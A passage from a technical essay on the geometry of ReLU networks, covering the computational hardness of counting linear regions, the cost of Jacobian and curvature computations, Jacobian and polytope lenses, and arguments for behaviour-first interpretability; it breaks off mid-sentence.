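Each neuron bends the function along a hyperplane, and only other neurons with the same hyperplane can cancel that bend. For example, max(0, x) − max(0, −x) has two neurons that switch at x = 0, but their bends cancel and the function equals x everywhere. Stargalla and colleagues group the neurons by hyperplane and use one equation per group to check whether the bends cancel. This takes polynomial time in the size of the network.

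Counting the regions is #P-hard under all six definitions. The proof starts from a known #P-hard problem, counting the cells into which a set of hyperplanes through the origin cuts a space. Any such set can be turned into a network with one hidden layer and one region per cell, so a quick method for counting the regions of every one-hidden-layer network could also count the cells.

The network has one neuron for each hyperplane and returns the sum of the neurons' outputs. Each neuron switches on or off at its hyperplane, and all of them are on at one chosen point that lies on none of the hyperplanes. Each cell then has its own activation pattern.

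Each cell also has its own affine function, whose slope is the sum of the weight vectors of the neurons that are on. If two cells had the same function, the weight vectors of the neurons on only in the first would have the same total as those of the neurons on only in the second. But at a point in the first cell, the first group of neurons has positive weighted sums and the second group has negative ones, so the totals can't be equal. Since no two cells share an affine function, the six definitions give the same count.

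Nathan Linial proved that counting cells is hard by relating it to graphs, which are sets of points joined by edges. Give each point i a number xᵢ, and give each edge between i and j the hyperplane xᵢ = xⱼ. Within a cell, the same end of each edge always has the larger number. If we draw an arrow on each edge from the larger number to the smaller, the arrows never form a closed loop, and each loop-free way of drawing them corresponds to exactly one cell. A triangle has three edges, so there are eight ways to draw the arrows. Two of these form loops, which leaves six cells. Counting the loop-free ways to draw arrows on an arbitrary graph is #P-hard.

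The resulting networks are simple. Each neuron computes the difference of two inputs, all biases are zero, and the output is an unweighted sum.

### A logical formula inside a network

With two hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one region becomes hard under the last four definitions. Wang had already proved that deciding whether a network has more than K regions is NP-hard for any fixed K, but that construction needed more layers as the number of inputs grew. Stargalla and colleagues showed that two hidden layers are enough.

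The proof starts from the *satisfiability problem*, or SAT. A SAT formula is a list of clauses, such as "x₁ is false" or "x₁ is true or x₂ is true", each of which requires at least one of its conditions to hold. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. SAT is NP-hard. The proof turns any formula into a network that has more than one region exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so deciding whether a network has more than one region is NP-hard too.

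The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Each clause has a first-layer neuron that outputs a penalty. For the clause "x₁ or x₂", the penalty is max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), which is 1 if both variables are 0 and 0 if at least one is 1. For "not x₁", it is max(0, x₁).

Penalties alone aren't enough, because the network also accepts fractions. Four clauses with two conditions each can rule out all four assignments of two variables, yet the point (½, ½) makes all four penalties zero. To exclude such points, the construction adds a function τ for each variable, built from four more first-layer neurons. The value of τ(x) is minus the distance from x to 0 or to 1, whichever is nearer, so it is 0 at those two values and negative everywhere else. With n variables and ε = 1/(n + 1), the network computes

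$$f(x)=\max\Big(0,\ \varepsilon+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tau(x_i)-\text{(sum of the penalties)}\Big).$$

For the formula "not x₁, and x₁ or x₂", ε is ⅓. At the satisfying assignment (0, 1), every τ and penalty is 0, so the output is ⅓. At (1, 1), the first clause has a penalty of 1, so the output is 0. At (½, 1), the first τ is −½, and the output is also 0. The function is a small bump near (0, 1) and zero everywhere else, so it has more than one region. In general, there is a bump near each satisfying assignment. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, the function is zero everywhere and the network has one region.

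The question is also *NP-complete*, meaning it is NP-hard and a computer can quickly check a proof of a "yes" answer. Here the proof is two activation patterns with different affine functions. The result extends to any larger fixed number of hidden layers, because a pair of neurons can pass a number z through an extra layer as max(0, z) and max(0, −z).

The same construction applies to checking whether two networks compute the same function. They do exactly when their difference, which is itself a network, is zero everywhere. A computer can check this quickly for networks with one hidden layer, but a method that was quick in every case for networks with two or more would also solve SAT quickly.

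### Running time, estimates and memory

NP-hardness does not determine how slow the best method must be. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, the usual belief that NP-hard problems have no quick general solution. Under this hypothesis, no method solves SAT with three conditions per clause in time $2^{o(n)}$, where n is the number of variables and o(n) stands for anything that grows more slowly than n, such as √n. Because the networks built from formulas have one input per variable, if the hypothesis is true, no method can count regions in time $2^{o(n)}$ for networks with n inputs and two or more hidden layers, again under the last four definitions.

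This result describes how the running time grows but does not give the time for any particular size. A running time of $2^{n/100}$ would be consistent with it, and for 784 inputs that is only about 230 steps.

Limiting the number of inputs only partly solves the problem. A network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons has at most on the order of $n^{hd}$ regions, so a method that goes through all of them takes time polynomial in n for any fixed d and h. But the exponent grows with d. With one hidden layer, doubling the number of neurons multiplies the bound by about 16 for four inputs and by about 1,000 for ten.

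A better method would keep the power of n fixed and let d affect only the factor multiplying it. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) show that, under standard assumptions, no such method exists for questions such as whether any input gives a positive output. They conclude that going through all the regions is essentially the best general method for these questions. Stargalla and colleagues derive a similar limit on counting regions in networks with two or more hidden layers.

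Estimating the count is also hard. With a third hidden layer, Stargalla and colleagues replace the bump near each satisfying assignment with a standard bump that has exactly 2ⁿ linear pieces, where n is the number of variables. If the formula has k satisfying assignments, the network has 1 + k·2ⁿ open connected regions. The example formula above has two variables and one satisfying assignment, so its network has five regions.

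An unsatisfiable formula gives a network with one region, and a satisfiable formula gives one with at least 2ⁿ + 1, where n is the number of inputs. Any method guaranteed to estimate the number of regions to within a factor smaller than 2ⁿ + 1 could tell these cases apart, and so would solve SAT. With 784 inputs, it is NP-hard to distinguish one region from about 10²³⁶. Randomised methods don't avoid the problem unless they can solve NP-hard problems quickly.

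For two hidden layers, the proof uses k copies of the earlier network, each with its own inputs, and adds up their outputs. The sum has one region if the formula is unsatisfiable and at least 2ᵏ otherwise. This gives a weaker limit because the copies add inputs. For one hidden layer, nobody knows whether a good estimate of the number of regions is hard to compute.

Memory is less of an obstacle to counting activation regions. A computer can go through all the on-off settings in order, use linear programs to check whether each one occurs, and add 1 to a counter if it does, without storing the regions it has found. For 1,000 neurons, the counter needs about 1,000 bits, but the computer still has to go through about 10³⁰¹ settings. The same method works for proper activation regions.

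Affine regions require a different method because the same affine function can appear under many activation patterns, and storing every function already counted would take too much memory. Stargalla and colleagues go through every affine function whose coefficients are short enough to occur and check whether the network computes it anywhere. All three counts need only polynomial memory but take exponential time. For convex regions, it is not known whether any method is certain to finish, because there are infinitely many ways to divide the space into convex pieces.

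### What this implies for one trained network

Since these theorems describe the worst case, they don't prove that any particular network is hard to analyse. The SAT proofs use artificial networks that were never trained on data, with a single neuron in the second layer and weights of 0, ±1 and ±2. Stargalla and colleagues suggest developing algorithms for networks trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps. There is evidence that such networks have fewer regions, which might make faster algorithms possible. However, even a small number of regions can be hard to count. The network built from an unsatisfiable formula has only one region, but confirming this means proving that the formula has no solution.

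For a network with one hidden layer, the hyperplanes are typically in general position, and Zaslavsky's formula then gives the number of activation regions directly. Counting the regions is #P-hard in the worst case because of special arrangements such as the triangle, whose three planes meet in a line and form six cells instead of eight.

Special arrangements of region boundaries also occur in practice. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) trains ReLU networks to certify that a controlled system, such as a robot, always settles at its resting point. The network's output must be zero at that point and positive everywhere else nearby, so many of the boundaries pass through it. One example network, with two inputs and a single layer of eight neurons, divides the plane into 16 regions, the same number as eight lines through one point. Eight lines in general position would make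 37.

Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking such a network is hard in the worst case, but they enumerate the regions of small networks and check each region separately. Their method moves from region to region without assuming general position, and processors can work in parallel without a shared list. They report that it is more than 150 times faster than competing tools.

No such speed-up makes it feasible to list 10³⁰¹ regions. For a fully connected layer with 1,000 neurons and 784 inputs, training cannot reduce that number unless it moves the hyperplanes out of general position. But many of the regions may lie outside the range of valid pixel values, and a map restricted to valid images could omit those.

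## The case for measuring geometry only near chosen inputs

A network with 10³⁰¹ regions still applies only one affine function to any given image. Researchers who measure locally compute that function, or some property of it, only at the inputs they care about. In *Locally linear attributes of ReLU neural networks*, Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2023) describe running the network on the image, noting which neurons are on, setting the weights of the other neurons to zero and multiplying the layers' matrices. The product is the Jacobian, which, together with the output at that image, determines the affine function for the whole region.

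For a network with 784 inputs, one layer of 1,000 neurons and ten outputs, the Jacobian has 7,840 entries. Computing it takes about 8 million multiplications, ten times as many as running the network once, and this count doesn't depend on the number of regions. Sattelberg and colleagues merged affine functions with similar weights in networks trained on MNIST, and the networks kept much of their performance.

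### One direction at a time

A network is a chain of layers, so its Jacobian is a product of one matrix per layer, J = J_L ⋯ J₂J₁. The computer finds the output step Jv, called a *Jacobian-vector product*, by multiplying v by J₁, the result by J₂ and so on, so it only has to store vectors. A *vector-Jacobian product*, uᵀJ, starts from the last layer and gives the sensitivity of a weighted sum of the outputs, with weights u, to each input. Training uses the same backward calculation, so standard software already includes it.

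At a point in the example network where neurons 1 and 2 are on and neuron 3 is off, a unit step along x₁ changes the three neurons' sums by 1, 0 and −1. Neuron 3's change does not reach the outputs because the neuron is off. The outputs change by 2 and 0, which form the first column of the Jacobian. In the backward direction, the first output's weights on the three neurons are 2, 1 and 0. These give that output's sensitivities to the two inputs, 2 and 1, which form the first row.

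Each product takes about as much computation as one or a few runs of the network. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's J-lens* reports that for GPT2-medium (355 million parameters), a backward pass took 0.95 times as much arithmetic as a forward pass and 1.3 times as long. A forward product can give one column of the Jacobian and a backward product one row, so the full matrix takes as many passes as its smaller dimension. For the digit classifier above, this means ten backward passes rather than 784 forward ones.

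### The full matrix for a language model

Suppose a language model takes 1,000 tokens as input, each with an embedding of 4,096 numbers, and scores 128,000 possible next tokens. The input then has about 4.1 million numbers. The Jacobian of the scores has 128,000 × 4,096,000 entries, or about 5 × 10¹¹, which take up 2 terabytes at 4 bytes each. The pullback metric has a row and a column for every input number, so it has about 1.7 × 10¹³ entries and takes up 67 terabytes.

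Most of the Jacobian is redundant if the model computes its scores by multiplying a final vector of 4,096 numbers by a fixed matrix, as language models usually do. Storing the Jacobian of that vector is then enough. It has 1.7 × 10¹⁰ entries, or 67 gigabytes, and takes 4,096 backward passes to compute instead of 128,000.

A backward pass requires roughly two operations per parameter and token. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the smaller Jacobian would therefore take about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations for a single input. *Anthropic's J-lens* estimates that computing Jacobians between hidden layers of GPT2-medium for 1,000 prompts would take a similar number of operations, 8 × 10¹⁶, or more than six hours on one L4, a modest data-centre processor. Computing one full Jacobian for a long text is therefore feasible, but computing one for each of a million texts would require a very large amount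 of computation.

The metric in this example is highly degenerate. The input affects the scores only through the final 4,096 numbers, so at least 4,091,904 of the 4,096,000 independent input directions have no first-order effect. The area factor √det(JᵀJ) is therefore zero at every input. One remedy is to use the metric only along the surface the data lies on, as *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* does. This works only if every non-zero step along the surface changes the output to first order. For the cup on the turntable, a single product Jv would be enough, where v is the rate at which the picture changes as the cup turns.

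### Estimates from a few products

An analyst can learn a lot about a Jacobian J without computing all of it. For example, they can estimate the *trace* of the pullback metric, which measures the network's total sensitivity at a point. The trace is the sum of the metric's diagonal entries, each of which is the squared output movement for a unit step along one input. To estimate it, the analyst sets each entry of a vector z to +1 or −1 at random and calculates ‖Jz‖². On average this equals the trace, because the contributions from pairs of different inputs cancel.

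In the example network, the metric has diagonal entries 4 and 2, so the trace is 6. The probe (1, 1) gives 10 and the probe (1, −1) gives 2, so each is off by 4, but their average is exactly 6. Averaging m independent probes divides the typical error by √m. For any pullback metric, the standard error is at most √(2/m) times the trace, so 200 probes are enough for 10% accuracy whether the network has two inputs or 4 million. Reaching 1% accuracy takes up to 20,000 probes. The error is largest when a single direction accounts for most of the sensitivity.

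To find the most important directions, which the trace doesn't identify, researchers use the *singular value decomposition*. It finds perpendicular input directions that the Jacobian maps to perpendicular output directions. The *singular values* are the factors by which the Jacobian scales lengths along those input directions. Here they are about 2.29 and 0.87, and their product is the area factor, 2.

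A simple way to find the most stretched direction is to start with any vector and repeatedly multiply it by JᵀJ. Each round takes one Jacobian-vector product and one vector-Jacobian product, so the computer never has to build the metric. Starting from (1, 0), the example gives (4, 2), then (20, 12), then (104, 64). The ratio of the second coordinate to the first goes from 0.5 to 0.6 to 0.615, approaching the exact value of 0.618. Each round multiplies the error by (0.87/2.29)², or about 0.15. The method would be much slower if the two largest singular values were nearly equal. *Lanczos iteration* usually converges faster because it combines the vectors from all the rounds.

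To find several directions at once, one can apply J to a batch of random vectors and keep only the part of J whose outputs lie in the span of the results. Halko, Martinsson and Tropp proved that with 21 random vectors, the expected error is at most √2 times that of the best approximation that uses only ten directions. However, if the sensitivity is spread over thousands of directions, even the best ten-direction approximation is poor.

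### The distance to a decision boundary

The gradient (the vector of derivatives of a single output) can also be used to estimate how far an input is from being classified differently. If g is the difference between the top two scores, the nearest point where they are equal is about g/‖∇g‖ away. Computing this takes one forward and one backward pass. The example classifier assigns an input to class A if h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2 is positive. At the point (1, 2), this expression is 1 and its gradient is (1, 1), so the estimate is 1/√2, or about 0.71. This estimate is exact because the nearest boundary point, (½, 1½), lies in the same first-layer region. At (0.2, 3), the estimate is 0.85 but the true distance is 1.02, because the boundary bends at the edge of the region before reaching the point predicted from the gradient.

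More accurate methods search for the boundary itself. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured boundary distances and curvatures in the full input space rather than a projection of it. They compared several architectures and training methods and found that the training method affected both quantities much more than the architecture or the accuracy on test images did.

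*Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) proposes measuring the size of the whole decision boundary by random sampling. The method estimates the volume of points within a small distance ε of the boundary, which is approximately proportional to the boundary's size. The number of samples needed depends on how rare these points are, not directly on the number of inputs. If one point in a million lies that close, an estimate with a typical error of 10% takes about 100 million samples.

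### Measuring changes in volume

In high dimensions, the area factor becomes a volume factor. When the metric is degenerate, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues use the product of the non-zero singular values instead. A small singular value changes this product as much as a large one does, so the top few directions aren't enough to calculate it. For classifiers trained on MNIST, the product was also too small to compute reliably, so the team calculated its logarithm. They warn that with longer training some eigenvalues of the metric (the squares of the singular values) could fall below 10⁻³²⁰, near the smallest positive number that the 64-bit format can store. Dropping the smallest eigenvalues would avoid this problem but might also hide the effect the team was looking for.

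The largest network studied was ResNet-34, an image classifier with 34 layers, trained on CIFAR10. It turns 3,072 input numbers into 512 features. For the 50-layer version, an exact calculation for a single image needed more than 80 gigabytes of memory, which was more than any one publicly available graphics processor had in 2023. The software probably used most of that memory for intermediate results, since ResNet-50 normally has 2,048 final features and a Jacobian of that size takes up only 25 megabytes. If so, computing the Jacobian a few rows at a time would have needed much less memory.

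In ResNet-34 too, the volume factor was largest near decision boundaries, for example between a horse and a frog. When the network misclassified a plane as a ship, the factor also rose around the false boundary. The team found the same pattern in a network trained without labels using Barlow Twins. In networks trained with SimCLR, another label-free method, the factor fell near the boundaries instead. SimCLR forces all features onto a sphere, and the team suspects that straight-line distance between features is the wrong output metric for it. Most of these measurements come from lines and planes through two or three images, which may not be typical of the whole space.

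### Second derivatives and curvature

The *Hessian* of an output is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes as the input moves. For 4.1 million inputs, each output has a Hessian as large as the pullback metric. The product of a Hessian and a vector is the rate at which the gradient changes along that vector. Computing this product takes only a few passes, much less computation than the full matrix needs, so an analyst can estimate the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues in much the same way as those of JᵀJ.

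For a ReLU network, these products are zero at almost every input, because the network is affine inside each region and its second derivatives vanish there. Its slope changes only at the boundaries between regions, where the second derivatives don't exist. The second derivatives of a training loss can still be non-zero, because the loss is usually a curved function of the outputs. If H is the loss's Hessian with respect to the outputs, its Hessian with respect to the inputs is JᵀHJ inside a region.

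The metric can also be curved. In a flat space, the area of a small disc is π times the square of its radius, but on a sphere it is slightly smaller. The *Riemann tensor* records these departures from flatness in every combination of directions. With n inputs, it has n⁴ entries, of which n²(n² − 1)/12 are independent. There is one independent entry for two inputs, 31 billion for an MNIST digit and 2 × 10²⁵ for the 1,000-token text.

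| Quantity for the 1,000-token text | Number of entries | Memory at 4 bytes per entry |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of one score | 4.1 million | 16 megabytes |
| Jacobian of the final vector | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ | 67 gigabytes |
| Jacobian of all scores | 5.2 × 10¹¹ | 2.1 terabytes |
| Pullback metric | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 67 terabytes |
| Hessian of one score | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 67 terabytes |
| Riemann tensor, independent entries | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10¹³ terabytes |

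The *Ricci scalar* condenses the Riemann tensor into one number per point, but computing it is hard even for small networks. In an early version of their work, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues used general-purpose differentiation software to calculate it for networks with two inputs. They later found that numerical errors had made the results consistently too high, and recalculated the values with an explicit formula. The corrected patterns were harder to interpret than those in the volume factor. The researchers did not attempt the calculation for MNIST. The Ricci scalar wouldn't help with ReLU networks, because the metric is constant inside each region and the curvature there is therefore zero. The usual definition also fails when the metric is degenerate, because it uses the metric's inverse.

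### Shortest paths

Mathematicians call the shortest path between two inputs under the pullback metric a *geodesic*. A path γ(t) that runs from one input at t = 0 to the other at t = 1 has length

$$\int_0^1\|J(\gamma(t))\,\gamma'(t)\|\,dt.$$

Measuring one path takes little compute, because each point on it needs a single Jacobian-vector product. Finding the shortest path takes much more. The classical equation for geodesics uses the derivatives of every entry of the metric, which is about 3 × 10¹⁹ derivatives for the 1,000-token text. The alternative is to place, say, 100 points along the path and move them gradually to shorten it. That means adjusting 410 million numbers, and each round takes about 100 forward and 100 backward passes. The result may be only a local optimum, a path that no small change would shorten. With a degenerate metric, two different inputs have distance zero if some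 path between them leaves the output unchanged.

Geodesics are easier to compute in spaces with few dimensions. In *Latent Space Oddity* (2018), Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg computed them for models that turn a short list of numbers into data such as images of handwritten digits. These models give a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every pixel, and the expected metric is $J_\mu^{\top}J_\mu+J_\sigma^{\top}J_\sigma$. This metric is a matrix with one row and one column per number in the list, so it stays small even when the images have many pixels.

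### Language models at a single input

In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, James Golden (2025) computed a different kind of Jacobian for much larger models. Many steps in a language model have the form A(x)x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input x. For example, the Swish function multiplies x by sigmoid(x), a number between 0 and 1. Golden freezes every such A(x) at its value for the chosen input before differentiating. The result, the *detached Jacobian*, has one matrix per token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding the results gives the model's final vector almost exactly.

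The detached Jacobian reproduces the model's output at one input, but it is not the model's derivative and doesn't measure how the output responds to a small change. For example, at x = 2, sigmoid(x) is 0.881 and Swish, which is x × sigmoid(x), returns 1.762. Holding sigmoid(x) fixed gives a slope of 0.881, which reproduces the output when multiplied by 2. The true derivative is 1.091, which gives 2.18 when multiplied by 2. But when x rises to 2.1, Swish rises by 0.109, as the true derivative predicts, while the fixed slope predicts a rise of only 0.088. In the published version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), Golden calls the models "pointwise linear" and notes that the matrices would be very different a short distance away.

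The earlier version extends to a compressed copy of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and the published version to Qwen 3 with 14 billion. For a text of eight tokens, Golden reports that the full calculation took about 10 seconds for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and 20 seconds for the Qwen model. The 20-second figure is puzzling because it refers to 64-bit numbers on a processor with 40 gigabytes of memory, and the model's weights alone would take up 112 gigabytes at that precision. For longer texts, Golden used Lanczos iteration. On Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, he found the top 16 singular vectors for texts of up to 100 tokens. The longest text he tried had just over 400 tokens, and for that he used a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory and computed only the top singular vector for each token.

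A few directions dominated the matrices. One measure of this is the *stable rank*, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, which is 1 if only one singular value is nonzero. Across 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.06 in Llama 3.2 and 1.01 in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the leading directions corresponded to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "most".

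Accurate reconstruction doesn't show that these matrices describe how the model works. For any non-zero input x and any output y, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² turns x into y exactly and has a stable rank of 1. Golden's matrices are more plausible descriptions because he derives them from the model's own layers, but showing that their directions are meaningful requires other evidence. In one test, he took a middle-layer matrix computed for "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of "Here is a painting of the" and mixed the result into Qwen's activations. The model continued with a description of the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden presents three examples of this kind as pilot results.

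### Averaging over many inputs

A Jacobian computed for one text may not hold for another, so some researchers average over many texts. In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which averages the Jacobian from a middle layer to the last layer over many prompts and token positions. They use it to find directions inside the model that affect the words it produces. Individuals can run the method too, since an independent reproduction, *JLence*, ran on a Mac with 64 gigabytes of memory for models with up to 9 billion parameters.

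An average can behave very differently from the matrices that go into it. A quarter turn to the left and a quarter turn to the right each preserve the length of every vector, but their average sends every vector to zero. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, compared individual and average Jacobians in four language models and found that their singular values could differ greatly. They also proved that the average stretches a unit vector v by

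$$a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

Here a(v) is the average size of the response to a small step along v. The factors ρ_τ(v) and ρ_c(v) lie between 0 and 1, and measure how consistent the response is across token positions and across texts. The lens therefore gives more weight to directions with large, consistent effects. Ostrow and colleagues mention the instruction "today is opposite day", which would change how a model has to process everything else in the text. If a direction had a strong effect in every text, but the effect was reversed in half of them, it would cancel out in the average.

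## The case for starting from a behaviour instead of the whole input space

A Jacobian averaged over thousands of texts describes how a language model generally reacts to small changes in its input, but not why it refused one particular request. Researchers who start from a behaviour decide what they want to explain before they analyse the network. To study refusals, they might collect requests that the model refuses and similar ones that it grants, then look inside the network for what causes the different responses.

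*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) draws on philosophical accounts in which scientists looking for a mechanism usually start from phenomena, meaning "events, behaviours or conditions that call for explanation". The paper recommends studying odd behaviour in edge cases and patterns in a model's failures, because these can point to a specific algorithm. Testing alone isn't enough, since it treats the model as a black box. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reserves the term "mechanistic" for work that examines the activations and parameters behind the outputs.

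*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes finding the role of a given component from finding the components that fill a given role. Starting from a behaviour means fixing the role and searching for the components. The paper also notes that spline theory, the mathematics behind region maps, has not produced objects that are easy to use for interpretability.

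The argument against describing the whole input space would hold even if computing the full map took no effort. The map is too long to explain anything, it mostly covers inputs that nobody will send, its regions don't correspond to behaviours, and answering a specific question usually requires only a few of its entries.

### What a complete map would contain

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) argues that an interpretation should match the model's internal computation, consist of parts that people can describe individually, and have a short description. A region map is very long. One of the network sizes that Drammis and colleagues mapped has 441 input pixels, two layers of 15 neurons and 15 classes. A network of this size has 7,110 weights and constants, and writing out the affine function of a single region takes 6,630 numbers. With a hundred million regions, the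 full map would be almost a hundred million times as long as the list of weights and constants. Reading it at one second per region would take more than three years.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging interpretability work by whether it leads to concrete decisions and interventions outside the field. By that standard, a finished map of the input space is useful only if someone can find the entries relevant to a decision.

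Most of the map would also describe inputs that never occur. Suppose the pixels of a 64 by 64 photograph have values between 0 and 1, and we count an image as realistic if every pixel is within 0.1 of the same pixel in some real photograph. Each photograph then covers at most 0.2⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about 10⁻²⁸⁶³, of the space. Even 10²⁰ photographs, more than ten billion for every person alive, would cover at most about 10⁻²⁸⁴³ of it.

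This calculation measures volume, but a tiny volume can still contain a great many regions. It also assumes that users are honest. An attacker can send an image that looks like static, so a security guarantee may have to cover the part of the space that ordinary users never reach.

The third step is that inputs with similar meanings need not be close together in the input space. A model should refuse a dangerous question in English, its French translation and a long story with the same question hidden in it. Yet these texts have few tokens in common, and texts of different lengths are points in spaces of different dimensions. Similarly, two photographs of cats can be very far apart when we compare them pixel by pixel.

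A single region can also contain different behaviours. In the triangle of the seven-region example network, the two outputs are 2x₁ + x₂ and 1 − x₁. If the larger output decides the class, (0.1, 0.1) belongs to the second class, with scores of 0.3 and 0.9, and (0.5, 0.4) belongs to the first, with scores of 1.4 and 0.5, even though both points have the same activation pattern.

A region's matrix doesn't show whether the region is for cats or for refusals. People have to add those labels by looking at examples. A million labelled images fall in at most a million regions, so in a network with 10³⁰¹ regions, almost all regions would contain no example.

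### A question that needs two regions

The fourth step is easiest to see in the network that Stargalla and colleagues use to compare definitions of a region. The network computes max(−y, min(0, −x)) with two layers of three neurons, and five of its activation regions are two-dimensional.

| Where | First-layer neurons on | Second-layer neurons on | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x > 0, y > x | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | −x |
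| x > 0, 0 < y ≤ x | 1, 2 | 2 | −y |
| x ≤ 0, y > 0 | 2 | 1, 2 | 0 |
| x ≤ 0, y < 0 | 3 | 3 | −y |
| x > 0, y < 0 | 1, 3 | 3 | −y |

Suppose we want to know whether the output can be positive when x and y are both positive. The first-layer sums are x, y and −y, so neurons 1 and 2 are on and neuron 3 is off. The second layer therefore receives x, y and 0, and its sums are y − x, y and 0. Its second neuron is on and its third is off. Its first neuron is on only if y > x, in which case the output is (y − x) − y = −x. Otherwise the output is −y. Both values are negative, so the output cannot be positive.

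The six neurons have 64 possible on-off settings, but the question fixes five of the neurons, so there are only two cases to check. The other three regions are irrelevant, even though the output is positive in two of them.

In a larger network, the saving depends on the question. A question that leaves k neurons undecided can involve up to 2ᵏ cases, and one about all possible inputs may leave every neuron undecided. The example is also unusually convenient because "x and y are positive" is a pair of inequalities. Nobody knows how to write "the user is asking for help with a crime" as inequalities on embeddings, so researchers have to study that kind of behaviour through example inputs. Each input requires only one region's affine function, but the results don't guarantee anything about untested inputs.

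### The polytope lens

Black and colleagues tried to find meaning while still using regions, which they call polytopes. Their approach, the polytope lens, divides the space of a hidden layer's activations rather than the space of pixels, using the on-off states of neurons from that layer onwards. For one late layer of InceptionV1, this space has 40,768 dimensions. Each region's code is its activation pattern over the chosen layers, and the *Hamming distance* between two codes is the number of neurons whose states differ.

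The proposed unit of meaning is a group of nearby regions. Regions on either side of a boundary normally differ in the state of one neuron, so their affine functions should be similar unless that neuron has unusually large weights. A network can treat two inputs alike by sending them to nearby regions. Researchers can then study groups of codes that occur in real data without listing every region.

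Black and colleagues looked for such groups by running HDBSCAN, which finds dense clusters of points, on activations from InceptionV1 and GPT2-small. For GPT2-small, they took six of the 1,024 tokens in each text and recorded 3,072 numbers for each. Most clusters had one recognisable meaning, such as a type of animal, strings of DNA or an emotional state. Clustering the codes by Hamming distance also worked, even though a code records only which neurons are on. One cluster in an early layer contained "http" and "https", and clusters in later layers contained decimal points or phrases about spans of time.

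These clusters don't show that regions are better units than directions. The team also used a standard factorisation method to find 64 directions in one layer of GPT2-small, and those directions largely had one meaning each too. A commenter on the online version of the paper wrote that we would expect a model to store similar examples close together. The commenter suggested a harder test, which is to take one direction with several meanings, record only each example's position along it, and check whether the positions form clusters with one clear meaning each. Such clusters would be more surprising, and stronger evidence for the polytope lens.

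The team also tested whether boundaries are denser between different kinds of input. For pairs of images, they divided the Hamming distance between the codes by the ordinary distance between the activations, because images of different classes tend to be further apart and so would have more boundaries between them even if the density were the same everywhere. In the trained InceptionV1, the density was lower for pairs from the same class than for pairs from different classes. The difference was small but statistically clear, and it grew towards the output. In an untrained network, the density was not lower within classes, so the effect comes from training and not just from using ReLU neurons.

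A third prediction was only partly right. If boundaries mark where a direction loses its usual meaning, scaling up an activation should change the predicted class where boundaries are dense. But boundary density peaked about halfway between zero and the original activation and fell as the team scaled the activation up, and the class still changed many times in the sparse areas far from zero. Black and colleagues concluded that boundaries mark only the inner limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

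The clusters also don't separate a meaning into parts. Researchers could not take a "sunny" component from a cluster of ducks photographed on sunny days and add it to another picture. One commenter asked how regions could help with this, and Black and colleagues called it one of the major questions to answer before polytopes could be really useful. They suggested looking for directions in the space of codes, but expected those directions to interact, so adding them would not always work.

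### Counting boundaries or measuring change

Another commenter questioned whether the regions were needed at all. Researchers could study the effect of scaling up an activation by measuring how much the network's derivative changes between the start and the end, instead of counting the boundaries in between. This also works for smooth activation functions such as tanh, which have no sharp boundaries.

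Lee Sharkey, a lead author on the polytope paper, replied that Balestriero and Baraniuk had already extended the theory to smooth functions in 2018. In that version, the on-off states in a code become numbers between 0 and 1. He accepted that the scaling experiment could be explained in other ways. The team had included it only to show a problem for researchers who treat features as directions without limiting the magnitudes at which they apply. His reply addresses smooth functions but doesn't show that counting boundaries is better than measuring the derivative.

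In the five-region network above, the derivative is the better measure of how differently the network treats two inputs. Moving from (1, −1) to (2, 1) changes the states of four of the six neurons, but the output is −y at both points, so the gradient stays at (0, −1). Moving from (2, 1) to (1, 2) changes only one neuron, but the gradient becomes (−1, 0). But only the codes record which neurons were involved, and a researcher who wants to know how the network computes its answer may need that information.

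A separate objection concerned transformers, which repeatedly rescale their activations to a roughly fixed length. If meaning depended on an activation's exact region, rescaling could change the meaning by moving the activation into a different region. The commenter thought training would therefore favour meaningful directions over meaningful regions. Black and colleagues found this reasonable, but replied that the layers are still nonlinear and that an explanation probably has to account for this somewhere. They added that if every boundary passed through the origin, rescaling would never move an activation across one, and regions would essentially be directions.

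By 2025, Sharkey and Dan Braun, his co-author on the polytope paper, were working on splitting a network's parameters into components. In episode 41 of the interview podcast AXRP (2025), Sharkey said his interest in this came partly from conceptual and practical problems with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding directions in activations.

### Behaviour as a query on the map

Supporters of exact maps can answer that a map's length doesn't matter if a computer searches it. A company can keep millions of salary records and still find out at once how many employees earn less than Anne. A question about a network's behaviour would likewise be a query on its map.

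Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2024), in *Query languages for neural networks*, develop this idea with formal logic. They write F for the network's function and allow formulas that refer to "every input" (∀) or "some input" (∃). The question about the five-region network becomes

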